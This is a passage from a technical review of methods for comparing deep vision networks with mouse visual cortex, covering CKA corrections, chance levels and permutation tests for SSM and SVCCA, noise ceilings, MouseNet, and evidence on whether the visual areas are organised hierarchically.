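Chun and colleagues' account contradicts an earlier paper, *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024), which recommended the stimulus-corrected version, called debiased CKA, for comparing populations of different sizes. Murphy and colleagues calculated CKA between random matrices with 1,024 rows, varying the number of columns in one of them from 10 to 250,000. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, but debiased CKA stayed at zero. Debiased CKA was also zero when they shuffled human brain responses so that the responses no longer matched the images.

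Chun and colleagues accept these results but reject the conclusion that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of neurons. Random matrices have a true CKA of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by any factor, so the test can't show whether the measure shrinks real similarities. Chun and colleagues also point out that ordinary CKA between random matrices approaches zero as the number of images grows, which shows that its false similarity comes from having too few images.

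The mathematics supports Chun and colleagues. Debiased CKA removes the false similarity that concerned Murphy and colleagues, but it does not put regions of different sizes on the same scale. Murphy and colleagues' brain scans averaged 997 voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) in V1 and 112 in a face-selective region of the left hemisphere. If both regions had a dimensionality of 300, debiased CKA would be 0.88 times its true value in V1 and 0.52 times its true value in the face region. Murphy and colleagues' finding that early regions best matched early network layers is less vulnerable to this problem, since it depends on comparing layers within each region.

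### More neurons or more images?

Xiong and colleagues worked out how the number of images and the number of neurons jointly limit precision. They studied a relative of linear CKA called centered kernel distance (CKD). While CKA measures the angle between two similarity matrices, CKD measures the distance between them, and its square does have an estimator that is correct on average. With $M$ images and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ neurons from the two systems, the variance of that estimator is at most proportional to

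$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1}{M}+\frac{1}{N_X}+\frac{1}{N_Y}$$

The result also applies to the centred form of RSA that is equivalent to linear CKA, if the analyst compares the matrices by distance instead of angle. The rate does not depend on how many dimensions the images vary along, so complex natural images don't require exponentially larger samples.

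Because $\varepsilon$ is a sum, the smaller sample limits the precision. Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the numbers of images and neurons about equal, unless one is much harder to increase. They tested this by ranking pairs of systems by similarity, using recordings from the same two macaques and trained networks. Roughly balanced samples gave rankings about as accurate as, or more accurate than, those from samples with ten times as many images or neurons but few of the other.

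By this standard, the mouse survey has too few images for its number of neurons. With 118 images, 2,000 neurons and a fully observed layer, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0090. Doubling the number of neurons would reduce it by only 3%, while doubling the number of images would reduce it by 47%.

The survey could have used more images without longer recordings. Its 5,900 presentations could have shown 2,950 images twice each, which would reduce $\varepsilon$ by about 90%. The measured response to each image would be noisier, but Xiong and colleagues' estimator needs only two presentations per image to remove the effect of noise on average. SSM and SVCCA, as Shi and colleagues used them, do not include this correction, so they benefit more from the 50 repeats.

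CKD couldn't simply replace them either, because it depends on the overall strength of the responses. Doubling every response in one system changes its distance from each network layer and can change which layer is closest. Calcium imaging doesn't provide an absolute scale for neural activity, so an analyst would first have to choose how to normalise the cortical and network responses.

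## Shuffled baselines, untrained networks and noise ceilings

A similarity score means little without knowing how high unrelated populations would score and how high a perfect model could score. Shi and colleagues estimated the lower limit in 2019 by shuffling the images, and they estimated the upper limit in the MouseNet paper by comparing the mouse recordings with themselves.

### The row shuffle

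To find the lower limit, Shi and colleagues randomly reordered the rows of the representation matrices, recalculated the similarity curves and plotted them as dashed grey lines. The shuffle destroys only the information about which response belongs to which image, so the cortical responses to a beach may be paired with the network's responses to a face. Each neuron keeps its mean and variance, and each population keeps its effective dimensionality and its full set of similarities between images.

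A score above the shuffled one therefore shows only that the two systems respond to the images in some related way. If the photographs from one of the three databases had higher contrast than the rest, two systems that responded to contrast alone would score above the shuffled baseline. An analyst could make the baseline stricter by shuffling images only within each database, so that differences between databases also raise the baseline score.

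### What unrelated populations score

When the images are shuffled, SSM averages 0, because each image pair in one system is equally likely to be matched with any pair in the other. Including the diagonal of the similarity matrices raises the average to about 0.025.

The chance level of SVCCA is much higher. The 40 directions kept from each system give 40 patterns across the images, each of length 1, and centring leaves 117 dimensions for them. A shuffle moves a network pattern $\mathbf q_k$ to a random position in those dimensions, so on average its squared dot product with any cortical pattern $\mathbf p_i$ is 1/117. The squared canonical correlations add up to the sum of all 40 × 40 squared dot products, so their average is

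$$\frac{1}{40}\times\frac{40\times 40}{117}=\frac{40}{117}\approx 0.34$$

*Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026), a finance paper, gives the same rule for independent data: the average squared correlation is the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples.

SVCCA averages the correlations themselves, so its chance level also depends on how widely the 40 values vary. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) gives the distribution of the squared correlations between two random subspaces. For large matrices it approaches a curve that Wachter described in 1980. With $r$ directions from each system, $n$ images and $c=r/(n-1)$ no greater than one half, averaging the square root over this curve gives

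$$\bar\rho=\frac{\sin\theta-\theta\cos\theta}{\pi c},\qquad \cos\theta=1-2c$$

| Images | Directions kept | Average squared correlation by chance | SVCCA by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 118 | 40 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 3,200 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With 118 images and 40 directions, two unrelated populations would have an SVCCA score of about 0.52, so a score of 0.5 can occur without any real similarity. The best-aligned of their 40 pairs of directions would have a correlation of about 0.94. These values are calculated from the formulas and do not appear in the papers on the mouse data.

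Raw SSM and SVCCA scores are not comparable because the two measures have different chance levels. Chance is near 0 for SSM and just above 0.5 for SVCCA. An SSM of 0.3 is therefore 30% of the way from chance to 1, while an SVCCA of 0.6 is only about 17% of the way. In the mouse comparison in Shi's thesis, the SSM axis has labels from −0.1 to 0.5 and the SVCCA axis has labels from 0.55 to 0.75. Even an SVCCA of 0.75 would be slightly less than halfway from chance to 1.

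### Chance levels for linear CKA

Ordinary linear CKA, without the correction for few images, can have an even higher chance level. Chun and colleagues give its value for two independent random matrices with $P$ images and $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ columns:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{P}{Q_a}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{P}{Q_b}\right)}}$$

With 118 images and 2,000 columns in each matrix, this is about 0.94. It rises to 0.97 if one matrix has 262,144 columns, like layer 1 of VGG16.

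Real responses have a lower chance level than random numbers because a few directions carry much of their variance. The size of this effect follows from the formula that writes linear CKA in terms of patterns and their variances. Under a shuffle, each squared dot product in the numerator again averages $1/(n-1)$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{shuffled}}]=\frac{\sqrt{\hat\gamma_a\,\hat\gamma_b}}{n-1}$$

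where $\hat\gamma_a$ and $\hat\gamma_b$ are the effective dimensionalities measured from the two matrices. Suppose a cortical population has a measured dimensionality of 80. Its chance score would be 0.34 with a layer of dimensionality 20 and 0.59 with a layer of dimensionality 60. The second layer could win even if neither had any relation to the cortex.

Murphy and colleagues saw this kind of effect in human data. Shuffling the images only slightly lowered the uncorrected CKA between V1 brain scans and two networks, and it made no difference for magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings. The scores rose from early to late layers with or without the shuffle, so a similarity curve can have a clear slope unrelated to the images. Murphy and colleagues suggest that uncorrected CKA picks up a general structure common to brain responses. A simpler explanation, based on the formula, is that shuffling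 leaves both dimensionalities unchanged.

The corrected CKA between V1 and early network layers fell gradually as a larger share of the images was shuffled. It did not change for a scene-selective region, which had shown no similarity to those layers before shuffling.

SVCCA keeps 40 directions from every layer, so its chance level is the same across layers, and subtracting that level does not change the pseudo-depth.

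### A permutation test

A single shuffled curve gives a rough idea of chance, but many shuffles also show how much chance scores vary. Gröger and colleagues use them for a permutation test. The analyst keeps one matrix fixed, shuffles the rows of the other $K$ times and counts how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\ \ge\ \text{real score}\}}{K+1}$$

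The 1s count the real order as one of the possible orders. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score, $p$ is 0.001, and with 99 shuffles it cannot go below 0.01. The test assumes that if the systems were unrelated, every pairing of their rows would be equally likely. Because the similarity score is the highest of 19 values, the score for each shuffle must also be the highest of its 19 values.

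The shuffle has to move whole images, because the 6,903 image pairs are not independent. If they were, chance SSM scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.012, and a score of 0.05 would look highly significant. But one unusual image affects 117 pairs at once. Suppose some images evoke weak responses, so that the neurons' constant background activity makes them resemble every other image. In an extreme case, each similarity is just the sum of two numbers, one for each image:

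$$S_{ik}=u_i+u_k$$

If both systems have this form, the Pearson correlation between their similarities equals the correlation between two lists of 118 numbers. Its standard deviation under shuffling is $1/\sqrt{117}$, or about 0.092, so a score of 0.05 is unremarkable. Real similarity matrices can fall anywhere between the two cases. Shuffling whole images gives the right spread wherever they fall, because pairs that share an image still share one after the shuffle.

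An SVCCA score can have a small p-value even when the match is weak. For random subspaces of the size in the mouse comparison, chance scores vary by only about 0.01. A score of 0.55 would be several standard deviations above chance, but less than a tenth of the way from chance to 1. Gröger and colleagues therefore also rescale the score. They find the threshold that shuffled scores rarely exceed, set any score below it to 0 and stretch the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. With a threshold of 0.53, an SVCCA score of 0.60 becomes 0.15.

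### Pixels, Gabor filters and untrained networks

A similarity score above the shuffled baseline does not show that the trained network contributes anything. To test that, the analyst needs baselines that respond to the same images in the right order but lack some of the trained network's properties.

| Baseline | What it includes | What a higher score for the trained network rules out |
|---|---|---|
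| Shuffled images | Each system's variances and dimensionality | The match is due to chance alignment |
| Pixels | The brightness and colour at each point | The raw images explain the match as well as the network does |
| Gabor filters | Responses to oriented edges | Those edge detectors explain it as well |
| Untrained network | The whole architecture, with random weights | The architecture explains it as well without training |

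Every similarity curve includes the pixel baseline as layer 0. Two photographs with a bright sky above dark ground have similar pixels, and they may evoke similar responses in any system that roughly preserves an image's layout. In the MouseNet paper, Shi and colleagues plot the SSM between the 64×64 pixels and each cortical population as a dotted line beside the networks' scores. Only the part of a network's score above that line is evidence that its processing improves the match.

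A Gabor filter is a patch of light and dark stripes that fades towards its edges. Neuroscientists have long used such filters to model the simple cells of V1, so comparing a deep network with them shows whether it improves on an older and much simpler account. *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale* used a bank of Gabor filters to predict the responses of mouse neurons. In cortical layer 6 of VISp, the predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.165, about as good as those from trained and untrained deep networks. The average over all areas hid this result. The researchers plan to try a larger set of filters, which would be a harder baseline to beat.

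An untrained network has the same filter sizes, pooling and growth in receptive fields as the trained one. This baseline is hard to beat because many random weighted sums of the pixels roughly preserve which images resemble each other. If the trained network scores no higher, an analyst can't credit learning to classify photographs for its similarity to visual cortex.

One untrained network may score unusually high or low by chance, so the comparison needs several sets of random weights. Shi and colleagues trained four copies of MouseNet from different starting weights and compared their SSM scores before and after training in each of 22 layers. With nine cortical populations, this makes 198 comparisons. About ten would appear significant at the 5% level even if training had no effect, so Shi and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The best-scoring layer may also change with training,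 so a claim about the similarity score requires comparing the trained network's best layer with the untrained network's.

### Split-half reliability and the noise ceiling

Noise in the recordings limits the score from above. Shi and colleagues measured each neuron's reliability by dividing its 50 trials per image into two random sets of 25. They averaged the responses within each set, calculated the correlation between the two averages across images, and took the mean over ten such splits. If a neuron's true responses vary across images with variance $\sigma_s^2$ and each trial adds independent noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$, this split-half reliability is approximately

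$$r=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2/25}$$

A perfect model has no noise of its own, and the analyst would compare it with the average of all 50 trials. Its expected correlation with the neuron is therefore $\sqrt{2r/(1+r)}$, which is higher than the reliability $r$. This correlation is 0.82 for a neuron with a reliability of 0.5 and 0.58 for one with a reliability of 0.2.

For the SSM noise ceiling, Shi and colleagues built one representation matrix from each half of the trials and calculated the SSM between the two. Both matrices contain noise, so a noise-free model could score above this ceiling. For example, if noise lowers each half's correlation with the true similarities to 0.8, the SSM between the halves will be about 0.64, but a perfect model would score about 0.8 against either half.

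The ceiling is also too high because both halves contain the same neurons. Recording only some of an area's neurons introduces errors that would lower the score of a model of the whole area, but these errors affect both halves in the same way and so do not lower the score between them. Chun and colleagues describe the same problem for CKA in recordings of macaque responses to 100 images shown 30 times. With their corrected estimator, responses on different trials were much more similar in V1 and V4 than in IT.

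### Selecting reliable neurons

Unreliable neurons can lower the ceiling by adding noise to the similarities between images. In the MouseNet study, Shi and colleagues ranked the neurons in each population (one cortical layer of one area) by reliability, dropped those below a threshold and recalculated the ceiling. This raised the ceiling for some populations, but a very high threshold leaves few neurons, which makes the similarities noisy again. For each population, Shi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest ceiling and called the result the "best noise ceiling". In Shi's thesis, the axis for these ceilings has labels from 0.2 to 0.9, and the axis for median reliability stops at 0.5.

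This procedure tends to overestimate the ceiling because it picks the highest of several noisy estimates and uses the same trials to select neurons and calculate the ceiling. If a neuron looks reliable partly by chance, the same chance agreement between the two halves will raise the ceiling. Selecting neurons on some trials and calculating the ceiling on others would avoid this. The network's score also has to be calculated from only the selected neurons. Otherwise, part of the gap between the score and the ceiling will come from noisy neurons that were excluded only from the ceiling.

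Selecting neurons can also change what the population represents. *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale* kept only neurons with a split-half reliability of at least 0.8. The table compares that paper's numbers with those in the MouseNet paper. The percentages are approximate because the two studies may have used different releases of the data.

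| Area | Neurons in the MouseNet paper | Neurons with reliability of 0.8 or more | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISp | 14,173 | 3,150 | 22% |
| VISl | 8,748 | 2,051 | 23% |
| VISal | 4,396 | 780 | 18% |
| VISpm | 4,771 | 493 | 10% |
| VISam | 2,040 | 189 | 9% |
| VISrl | 5,189 | 64 | 1% |

A score for VISrl based on 64 neurons describes a small minority of the area's neurons. The researchers plotted how their scores changed with the threshold and concluded that 0.7 or 0.75 might have worked better. Neurons that respond unreliably to photographs may respond well to movement, touch or the animal's own behaviour, so removing them improves the measurement but limits the claim to neurons that respond reliably to photographs.

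### Other animals as a reference

Individual animals differ, so even an excellent model of a species may not match one animal as well as that animal matches itself. Comparing the same area in two animals accounts for these differences. In Chun and colleagues' macaque data, networks matched V1 better than IT in absolute terms, but the two monkeys also resembled each other more in V1 than in IT. Relative to the agreement between the monkeys, the networks matched V1, V4 and IT about equally well.

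Researchers could do something similar with the mouse survey, in which every animal saw the same 118 images. They would divide the mice into two groups, build a representation matrix for each group and calculate the SSM between the two. Because the matrices would come from different neurons in different brains, the result would reflect individual differences and incomplete sampling as well as noise.

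The thesis provides a rough substitute by comparing different areas. VISp had an SSM of 0.60 with VISal and 0.56 with VISl, while VISam scored no higher than 0.24 with any other area and VISrl no higher than 0.30. In the 2019 paper, Shi and colleagues suggested that VISam and VISrl scored poorly against VGG16 because they do a different kind of processing. But an area that barely resembles the other mouse areas would also be expected to score low against VGG16. It may represent something different, or its recordings may be too noisy to resemble anything closely. Its split-half ceiling helps to separate these explanations, since two halves of the trials should agree well if noise isn't the problem. Neurons in VISam and VISrl have low reliability, which suggests that noise is at least part of the reason.

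### Reading a score between floor and ceiling

With both limits, an analyst can express a score $s$ as a fraction of the available range:

$$f=\frac{s-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The examples in the table are invented.

| Measure and floor | Floor | Score | Ceiling | Fraction of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM, shuffled images | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| SSM, shuffled images | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
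| SSM, pixels | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| SVCCA, shuffled images | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The first two rows have the same raw score, but the second is much closer to its ceiling. The third row shows that the pixels alone achieve most of the first row's score. Dividing a score by its ceiling is not enough. In the SVCCA row, 0.66 divided by 0.80 is 0.83, but the score is only halfway between chance and the ceiling.

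The fraction becomes unstable when the ceiling is low. If an area's score is 0.20 and its ceiling is 0.25 ± 0.05, the fraction could range from 0.67 to 1. The result must therefore reflect the uncertainty in both limits.

Subtracting a pixel baseline also does not remove everything that the network and the cortex both inherit from the pixels. Gröger and colleagues point to a method by Cui and colleagues (2022) that uses regression to remove the effect of shared input statistics. A partial correlation is a simple version. Suppose the similarities in a network layer have a correlation of 0.36 with those in a cortical area, and the pixel similarities have correlations of 0.30 with the area and 0.70 with the layer. The partial correlation between layer and area is

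$$\frac{0.36-0.30\times0.70}{\sqrt{(1-0.30^2)(1-0.70^2)}}\approx0.22$$

Subtracting the pixels' score from the layer's would have left only 0.06. The layer matches the area only slightly better than the pixels do, but much of its match comes from similarities that the pixels do not explain.

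## What the comparisons found in mouse visual cortex

Shi and colleagues compared six mouse areas with VGG16 in 2019 and found that every area matched layers near the middle of the network. VISp had the lowest pseudo-depth, and the other five areas had no clear order. VISam and VISrl had the lowest similarity scores on both SSM and SVCCA. Shi and colleagues concluded that mouse visual cortex represents fairly complex features, and that the areas beyond VISp work largely in parallel. Later studies also found the best matches well past the first layers, but their results differ on whether the areas form a sequence.

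### The match with middle layers

VISp matched later layers of VGG16 than the traditional view of V1 would predict. Neuroscientists have traditionally described V1 neurons as detectors of simple features such as edges, which would match the network's first few layers. Shi and colleagues took the later match as a sign that VISp's responses reflect several stages of processing, although the size of its receptive fields may explain part of the match.

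Conwell, Mayo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale*, repeated the comparison with over 110 networks. They used the same calcium imaging survey but kept only excitatory neurons with a split-half reliability of at least 0.8. They also dropped neurons whose strongest responses depended on the mouse's running speed. This left 6,619 neurons, about 11% of the total. The networks included 91 architectures trained on ImageNet, one architecture trained separately on 24 vision tasks, and 22 self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels.

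Conwell and colleagues scored every layer with RSA and with a regression. Their version of RSA is SSM without the diagonal and with a Pearson correlation in the last step. The regression compresses a layer into 4,096 random mixtures of its units and fits a weighted sum of these to each neuron's responses separately, with a penalty on large weights. In effect, it fits the weights on all images but one and predicts the response to the image left out. An area's regression score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, averaged over its neurons.

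With both measures, the best-matching layers were about a third of the way into the ImageNet-trained networks, somewhat earlier than the midpoint Shi and colleagues reported. Some of this gap may come from different ways of counting layers. Shi and colleagues left out VGG16's three fully connected layers, and including them would move layer 9 from 50% to 43% of the network's depth. The fraction also depends on where each network shrinks its feature maps.

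Gabor filters, which detect simple edges, matched the cortex less well than a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The filters averaged 0.07 with regression and 0.20 with RSA, while the ResNet50 scored 0.18 and 0.42. This difference supports the claim that mouse cortex represents more than edges, at least for neurons that respond reliably to photographs.

### Cortical layers and cell types

The survey identifies each neuron's cortical layer and transgenic line, so Shi and colleagues could also compare smaller groups of neurons with VGG16. SVCCA showed the same trends in these groups as in whole areas. With SSM, some groups scored higher than the area they came from, including layer 2/3 of VISl, layer 5 of VISpm, and VISpm neurons from the Slc17a7 line. Shi and colleagues suggest that such groups may represent features closer to VGG16's than the whole area does.

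VISl and VISpm as whole areas had lower SSM scores than VISp and VISal. Their scores also varied more between samples of neurons, which widened the range of possible pseudo-depths. Shi and colleagues did not identify the cause.

A few very active neurons could produce this pattern. Such neurons can dominate a similarity matrix, so the score would depend on how often a sample included them. A group without them could score higher than the whole area. Standardising each neuron's responses before calculating SSM would test this explanation. Having fewer neurons would tend to lower a group's score, so group size can't explain the higher scores. With six areas, four cortical layers and several cell types, some groups would probably score higher than their area by chance.

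### What training adds

In 2019, Cadena, Sinz and colleagues reported that a VGG16 with random weights predicted mouse neurons about as well as a trained one. Using regression, Conwell and colleagues found that the untrained version matched or beat the trained one in 17 of 91 architectures, including VGG16, the three other VGG networks they tested, and AlexNet. Across all 91, the trained versions scored 0.81 standard deviations higher on average. With RSA, the trained version scored higher in every architecture, by an average of 2.36 standard deviations.

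Untrained networks may do better with regression than with RSA because regression can give weight to the useful units in a random network and ignore the rest, whereas RSA uses all units as they are. Convolution also seems to help untrained networks. When Conwell and colleagues used regression, the networks that gained the most from training were transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not rely on convolution in the same way.

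In the MouseNet paper, Shi and colleagues examined training in a network based on mouse anatomy. An image passes through a model of the visual thalamus and then through seven cortical areas arranged in three levels. Each cortical area has three layers, which the signal normally crosses in the order 4, 2/3, 5. Together with the thalamus, this makes 22 regions. The number of channels in a region comes from its estimated number of excitatory neurons, divided by the number of positions in its map:

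$$c=\frac{n}{l_x\,l_y}$$

Layer 4 of VISp has about 108,623 such neurons and a 64×64 map, which gives 26 channels. Shi and colleagues used data from 428 tracing experiments to estimate the width and density of connections between areas, and removed connections at random to match the estimated densities. This left about 87,000 convolutional weights, compared with 14.7 million in VGG16. The model has no feedback connections and omits VISpm and VISam. Where mouse visual data were missing, Shi and colleagues used measurements from mouse auditory cortex and cat V1.

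After training on ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, MouseNet classified about 37% of test images correctly and VGG16 about 60%. Despite this gap, their best layers had similar SSM scores for most cortical populations in VISp, VISl and VISal.

SSM scores often peaked at an early or intermediate stage of training, while classification accuracy continued to improve. Shi and colleagues concluded that ImageNet classification is the wrong task for modelling these areas. From the peaks alone, it is safer to conclude that further training stopped increasing the similarity than that it reduced it. Even if the true similarity had levelled off, the highest of many noisy scores would usually come before the end of training.

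Training MouseNet significantly raised the SSM between layer 2/3 of VISp and two model regions, and lowered it for three others. For layer 2/3 of VISl, training raised the scores of seven regions. Layer 2/3 of the real VISl resembled the model's VISp more than the model's VISl, so the model's regions did not always best match the areas they represented. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because the real areas resemble one another more than they resemble any part of the model.

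MouseNet had a clearer advantage over VGG16 in the response properties of individual units. One of these properties is lifetime sparseness, which measures how selectively a neuron responds across $N$ images with average responses $r_i$:

$$S_L=\frac{1-\dfrac{1}{N}\dfrac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}}{1-\dfrac{1}{N}}$$

Lifetime sparseness is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every image and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. Training brought MouseNet's distribution of values much closer to the mouse's than it brought VGG16's. After training, MouseNet was also closer to the mouse in how selectively its units responded to the orientation of gratings. Anatomical constraints therefore improved the match on these properties without improving the SSM scores.

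Nayebi and colleagues tested whether a different kind of training would help. Their best-performing method was instance recognition, which needs no object labels and trains a network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same photograph and differently to other photographs. They used partial least squares regression to predict neurons' responses, fitting it on half of the 118 images and testing it on the other half. The table gives the median correlation between predicted and actual responses, corrected for noise and expressed as a percentage.

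| Network | Training | Image size in pixels | Neuropixels | Calcium imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Object labels | 224 | 26.0 | 20.4 |
| VGG16 | Object labels | 64 | 33.2 | 27.1 |
| VGG16 | Instance recognition | 64 | 37.8 | 28.7 |
| AlexNet | Object labels | 64 | 37.3 | 30.3 |
| AlexNet | Instance recognition | 64 | 41.3 | 31.6 |
| ResNet101 | Instance recognition | 64 | 39.9 | 31.6 |
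| MouseNet | Object labels | 64 | 31.1 | 25.9 |
| MouseNet | Instance recognition | 64 | 36.0 | 30.1 |
| Six-stream network | None | 64 | 33.7 | 29.3 |

On the Neuropixels data, reducing the image size raised VGG16's score by 7.2 points, and training without labels added another 4.6. Replacing VGG16 with the shallower AlexNet added 3.6 more. A shallow network is sufficient, but depth is not necessarily harmful, since ResNet101 came close to AlexNet on Neuropixels and equalled it on calcium imaging.

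The last row shows a network with six parallel streams, at most four convolutional layers deep. With random weights, it scored slightly higher than a trained VGG16. Training it with labels raised its Neuropixels score to 36.6, and the best self-supervised method raised it to 38.9. Most of its score therefore came from its architecture, the images and the flexibility of regression.

The benefit of training without labels was smaller in deeper networks. On the Neuropixels data, instance recognition improved AlexNet's score by 4.1 points over training with labels, but ResNet50's by only 1.7. This may help explain why Conwell and colleagues found almost no difference with regression between a self-supervised ResNet50, which scored 0.182, and one trained with labels, which scored 0.184.

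Researchers have also looked for tasks closer to what a mouse uses vision for. In the survey by Conwell and colleagues, the best task overall was segmenting an image into regions without naming the objects in it. They point out that networks trained on segmentation and object recognition also help simulated agents navigate, and suggest that navigation may shape the mouse's visual code.

Nayebi and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated rodent collecting rewards in a maze. The rodent earned an average reward of 297 when its visual system was trained by instance recognition on ImageNet, compared with 262 when it had learned from object labels. But networks trained on images from the maze predicted the responses of mouse neurons less well than networks trained in the same way on ImageNet. ImageNet's photographs may have been more useful because they were more varied or realistic than the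 simulated scenes.

### How close the best networks come

The highest RSA score that Conwell and colleagues found in any area was 0.538, for the segmentation network in VISal. The image similarities recorded in VISal had a reliability of 0.89, so a perfect model without noise would be expected to correlate with them at about √0.89, or 0.94. The network reached about 57% of that maximum. This percentage applies only to the selected reliable neurons.

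With regression, the best networks looked either poor or nearly as good as possible, depending on which ceiling their scores were compared with. On average, they scored 0.73 below the neurons' split-half reliability but only 0.10 below an "intermouse score", which Conwell and colleagues calculated by using the same regression to predict each neuron from neurons in the same area of other mice.

Nayebi and colleagues also used agreement between animals, which they call inter-animal consistency, as their ceiling. AlexNet trained by instance recognition reached 90% of this ceiling on the Neuropixels data. The VGG16 trained with labels on 224-pixel images, their stand-in for earlier models, reached 56%. These percentages and the raw scores imply that the responses of other mice predicted a neuron's responses with a corrected correlation of only about 0.46.

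This ceiling is low partly because the recordings contain few neurons. After selection, the Neuropixels data had 162 to 442 neurons per area, from five to eight animals, whereas a network layer provides thousands of units to predict from. When Nayebi and colleagues extrapolated to more neurons, the consistency between animals rose towards 1, and it also rose with the number of images. The 90% figure therefore means that the network predicted mouse neurons almost as well as the available recordings from other mice did. With more neurons and images, the same network could fall further below the ceiling.

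Changing how a network's units work can also raise its scores. Huang and colleagues compared spiking and ordinary versions of ResNet at the same depths, using Neuropixels recordings from the six mouse areas. Units in a spiking network add up their input over several time steps and send out a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The spiking versions scored significantly higher with SVCCA, RSA and regression, with an average gain of 6.6% across the mouse data and two macaque data sets. Huang and colleagues suggest that spikes and the use of time make these networks more like the brain, but their comparison does not separate the two effects.

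A model can make good predictions even if its internal stages don't resemble those in the animal. In *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) studied a large network trained directly on mouse recordings. They tracked how activity in each stage changed over time in response to moving gratings, lines and dots. In recordings from the mouse retina, different stimuli produced largely separate paths of activity. The network's early stages lacked this separation, and some of their units responded strongly to every stimulus because of errors at the edges of the image. A later recurrent stage distinguished the stimuli better, but its activity was still simpler than that of mouse V1.

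### Why VISam and VISrl scored low

VISrl's low score may come partly from the recordings. In the calcium imaging data for this area, Nayebi and colleagues found that agreement between animals differed greatly depending on whether they measured it with RSA or with methods that match or weight individual neurons. The Neuropixels data showed no such difference. The imaged region crossed the border from visual into somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, so they excluded the calcium imaging recordings from this area.

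The VISrl population in the 2019 study came from the same survey and probably included some of these neurons. This would help explain why so few VISrl neurons responded reliably to photographs. A low score for a mixture of visual and touch neurons is weak evidence of how VISrl processes images. The border problem does not apply to VISam, where noise and the smaller number of neurons remain possible explanations.

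Experiments with still photographs may also miss much of what VISrl represents. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* (Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper, 2026) compared a model of motion processing with Neuropixels recordings from mice watching natural movies. The model is a network with three groups of 800 units and feedback between groups. The first group learns to predict the next frame of a wildlife video, and each higher group learns to predict the future activity of the group below. The comparison with VISp, VISl and VISrl used RSA, with scores calculated separately for each mouse and divided by a noise ceiling.

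In all three areas, the model matched the mouse better than both a similar network trained to reproduce the current frame and a version without feedback. Training significantly improved the match in VISp and VISrl, but the improvement in VISl was borderline (p = 0.050). Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues report a significant advantage over VGG19, which learned from still photographs, only in VISrl. They expected the advantage to be greatest there because most studies find this area more sensitive to motion than VISl.

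The published statistics for VISl and VISrl appear to be swapped. The text reports no difference in VISl with p = 0.023, and an advantage in VISrl with p = 0.694. The degrees of freedom fit the opposite assignment, because the study had more mice for VISrl. Even with the values switched back, the result is weak. A p-value of 0.023 would not pass a Bonferroni correction for testing three areas, and a significant result in only one area does not show that the areas differ. It remains plausible that VISrl scored low because of the task and stimuli, but testing this requires a direct comparison between areas.

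### Do the areas form a sequence?

The 2019 paper is inconsistent even about VISp. In the main results, Shi and colleagues say that both SSM and SVCCA place VISp at a lower pseudo-depth than the other areas. When discussing image size, they say this is true of SVCCA "but not SSM". If the later statement is correct, the evidence for VISp's lower position comes only from SVCCA, whose pseudo-depths changed with image size, so that position could just reflect VISp's smaller receptive fields.

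The lack of a clear order among the other five areas is weak evidence that they work in parallel. Small differences between areas could be hard to see in VGG16's flat similarity curves, and the VGG19 check covered only widely spaced layers.

Conwell and colleagues combined results from many networks to look for smaller differences. In each network, they found the depth of the layer that best matched each area, then tested whether this depth differed between areas. The differences were significant with both regression and RSA. The depths broadly followed an order proposed by earlier anatomical and physiological studies, in which VISp leads to VISl along one pathway and to VISrl, VISal, VISpm and VISam, in that order, along another. Every significant difference between two areas was in the proposed direction.

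The effect was very small. Kendall's W, which measures how similar the networks' rankings of the areas are, was 0.04 for regression and 0.06 for RSA. It would be 1 if the rankings were identical and close to 0 if they were unrelated. With more than 100 networks, these values correspond to an average rank correlation of only about 0.03 to 0.05 between pairs of networks, so one network's ranking provides almost no information about another's.

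The significance test also treats the networks as independent observations, although all of them were compared with the same neurons. If the few reliable neurons in VISam happened to prefer complex features, many networks would place VISam late in the order for the same reason. Adding networks would lower the p-value without making the sample of neurons more representative. Repeating the test on different groups of mice would show whether the order holds for the areas in general or only for the neurons in this sample.

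Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on Neuropixels recordings and reached the opposite conclusion. In networks with more than 50 layers, the depth of the best layer differed significantly between areas with regression and RSA, but not with SVCCA. VISp and VISrl were out of the proposed order with regression, as were VISal and VISpm with RSA. Huang and colleagues favour a parallel organisation, though they acknowledge that a sequence may exist but be too weak for current networks to detect. The same measures clearly separated V4 from IT in macaques, but with many more images.

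| Study | Recordings | Measure | Differences in depth between areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2019 | Calcium imaging | SVCCA | VISp lowest, no clear order among the rest |
| Shi and colleagues, 2019 | Calcium imaging | SSM | Conflicting statements about VISp, no clear order among the rest |
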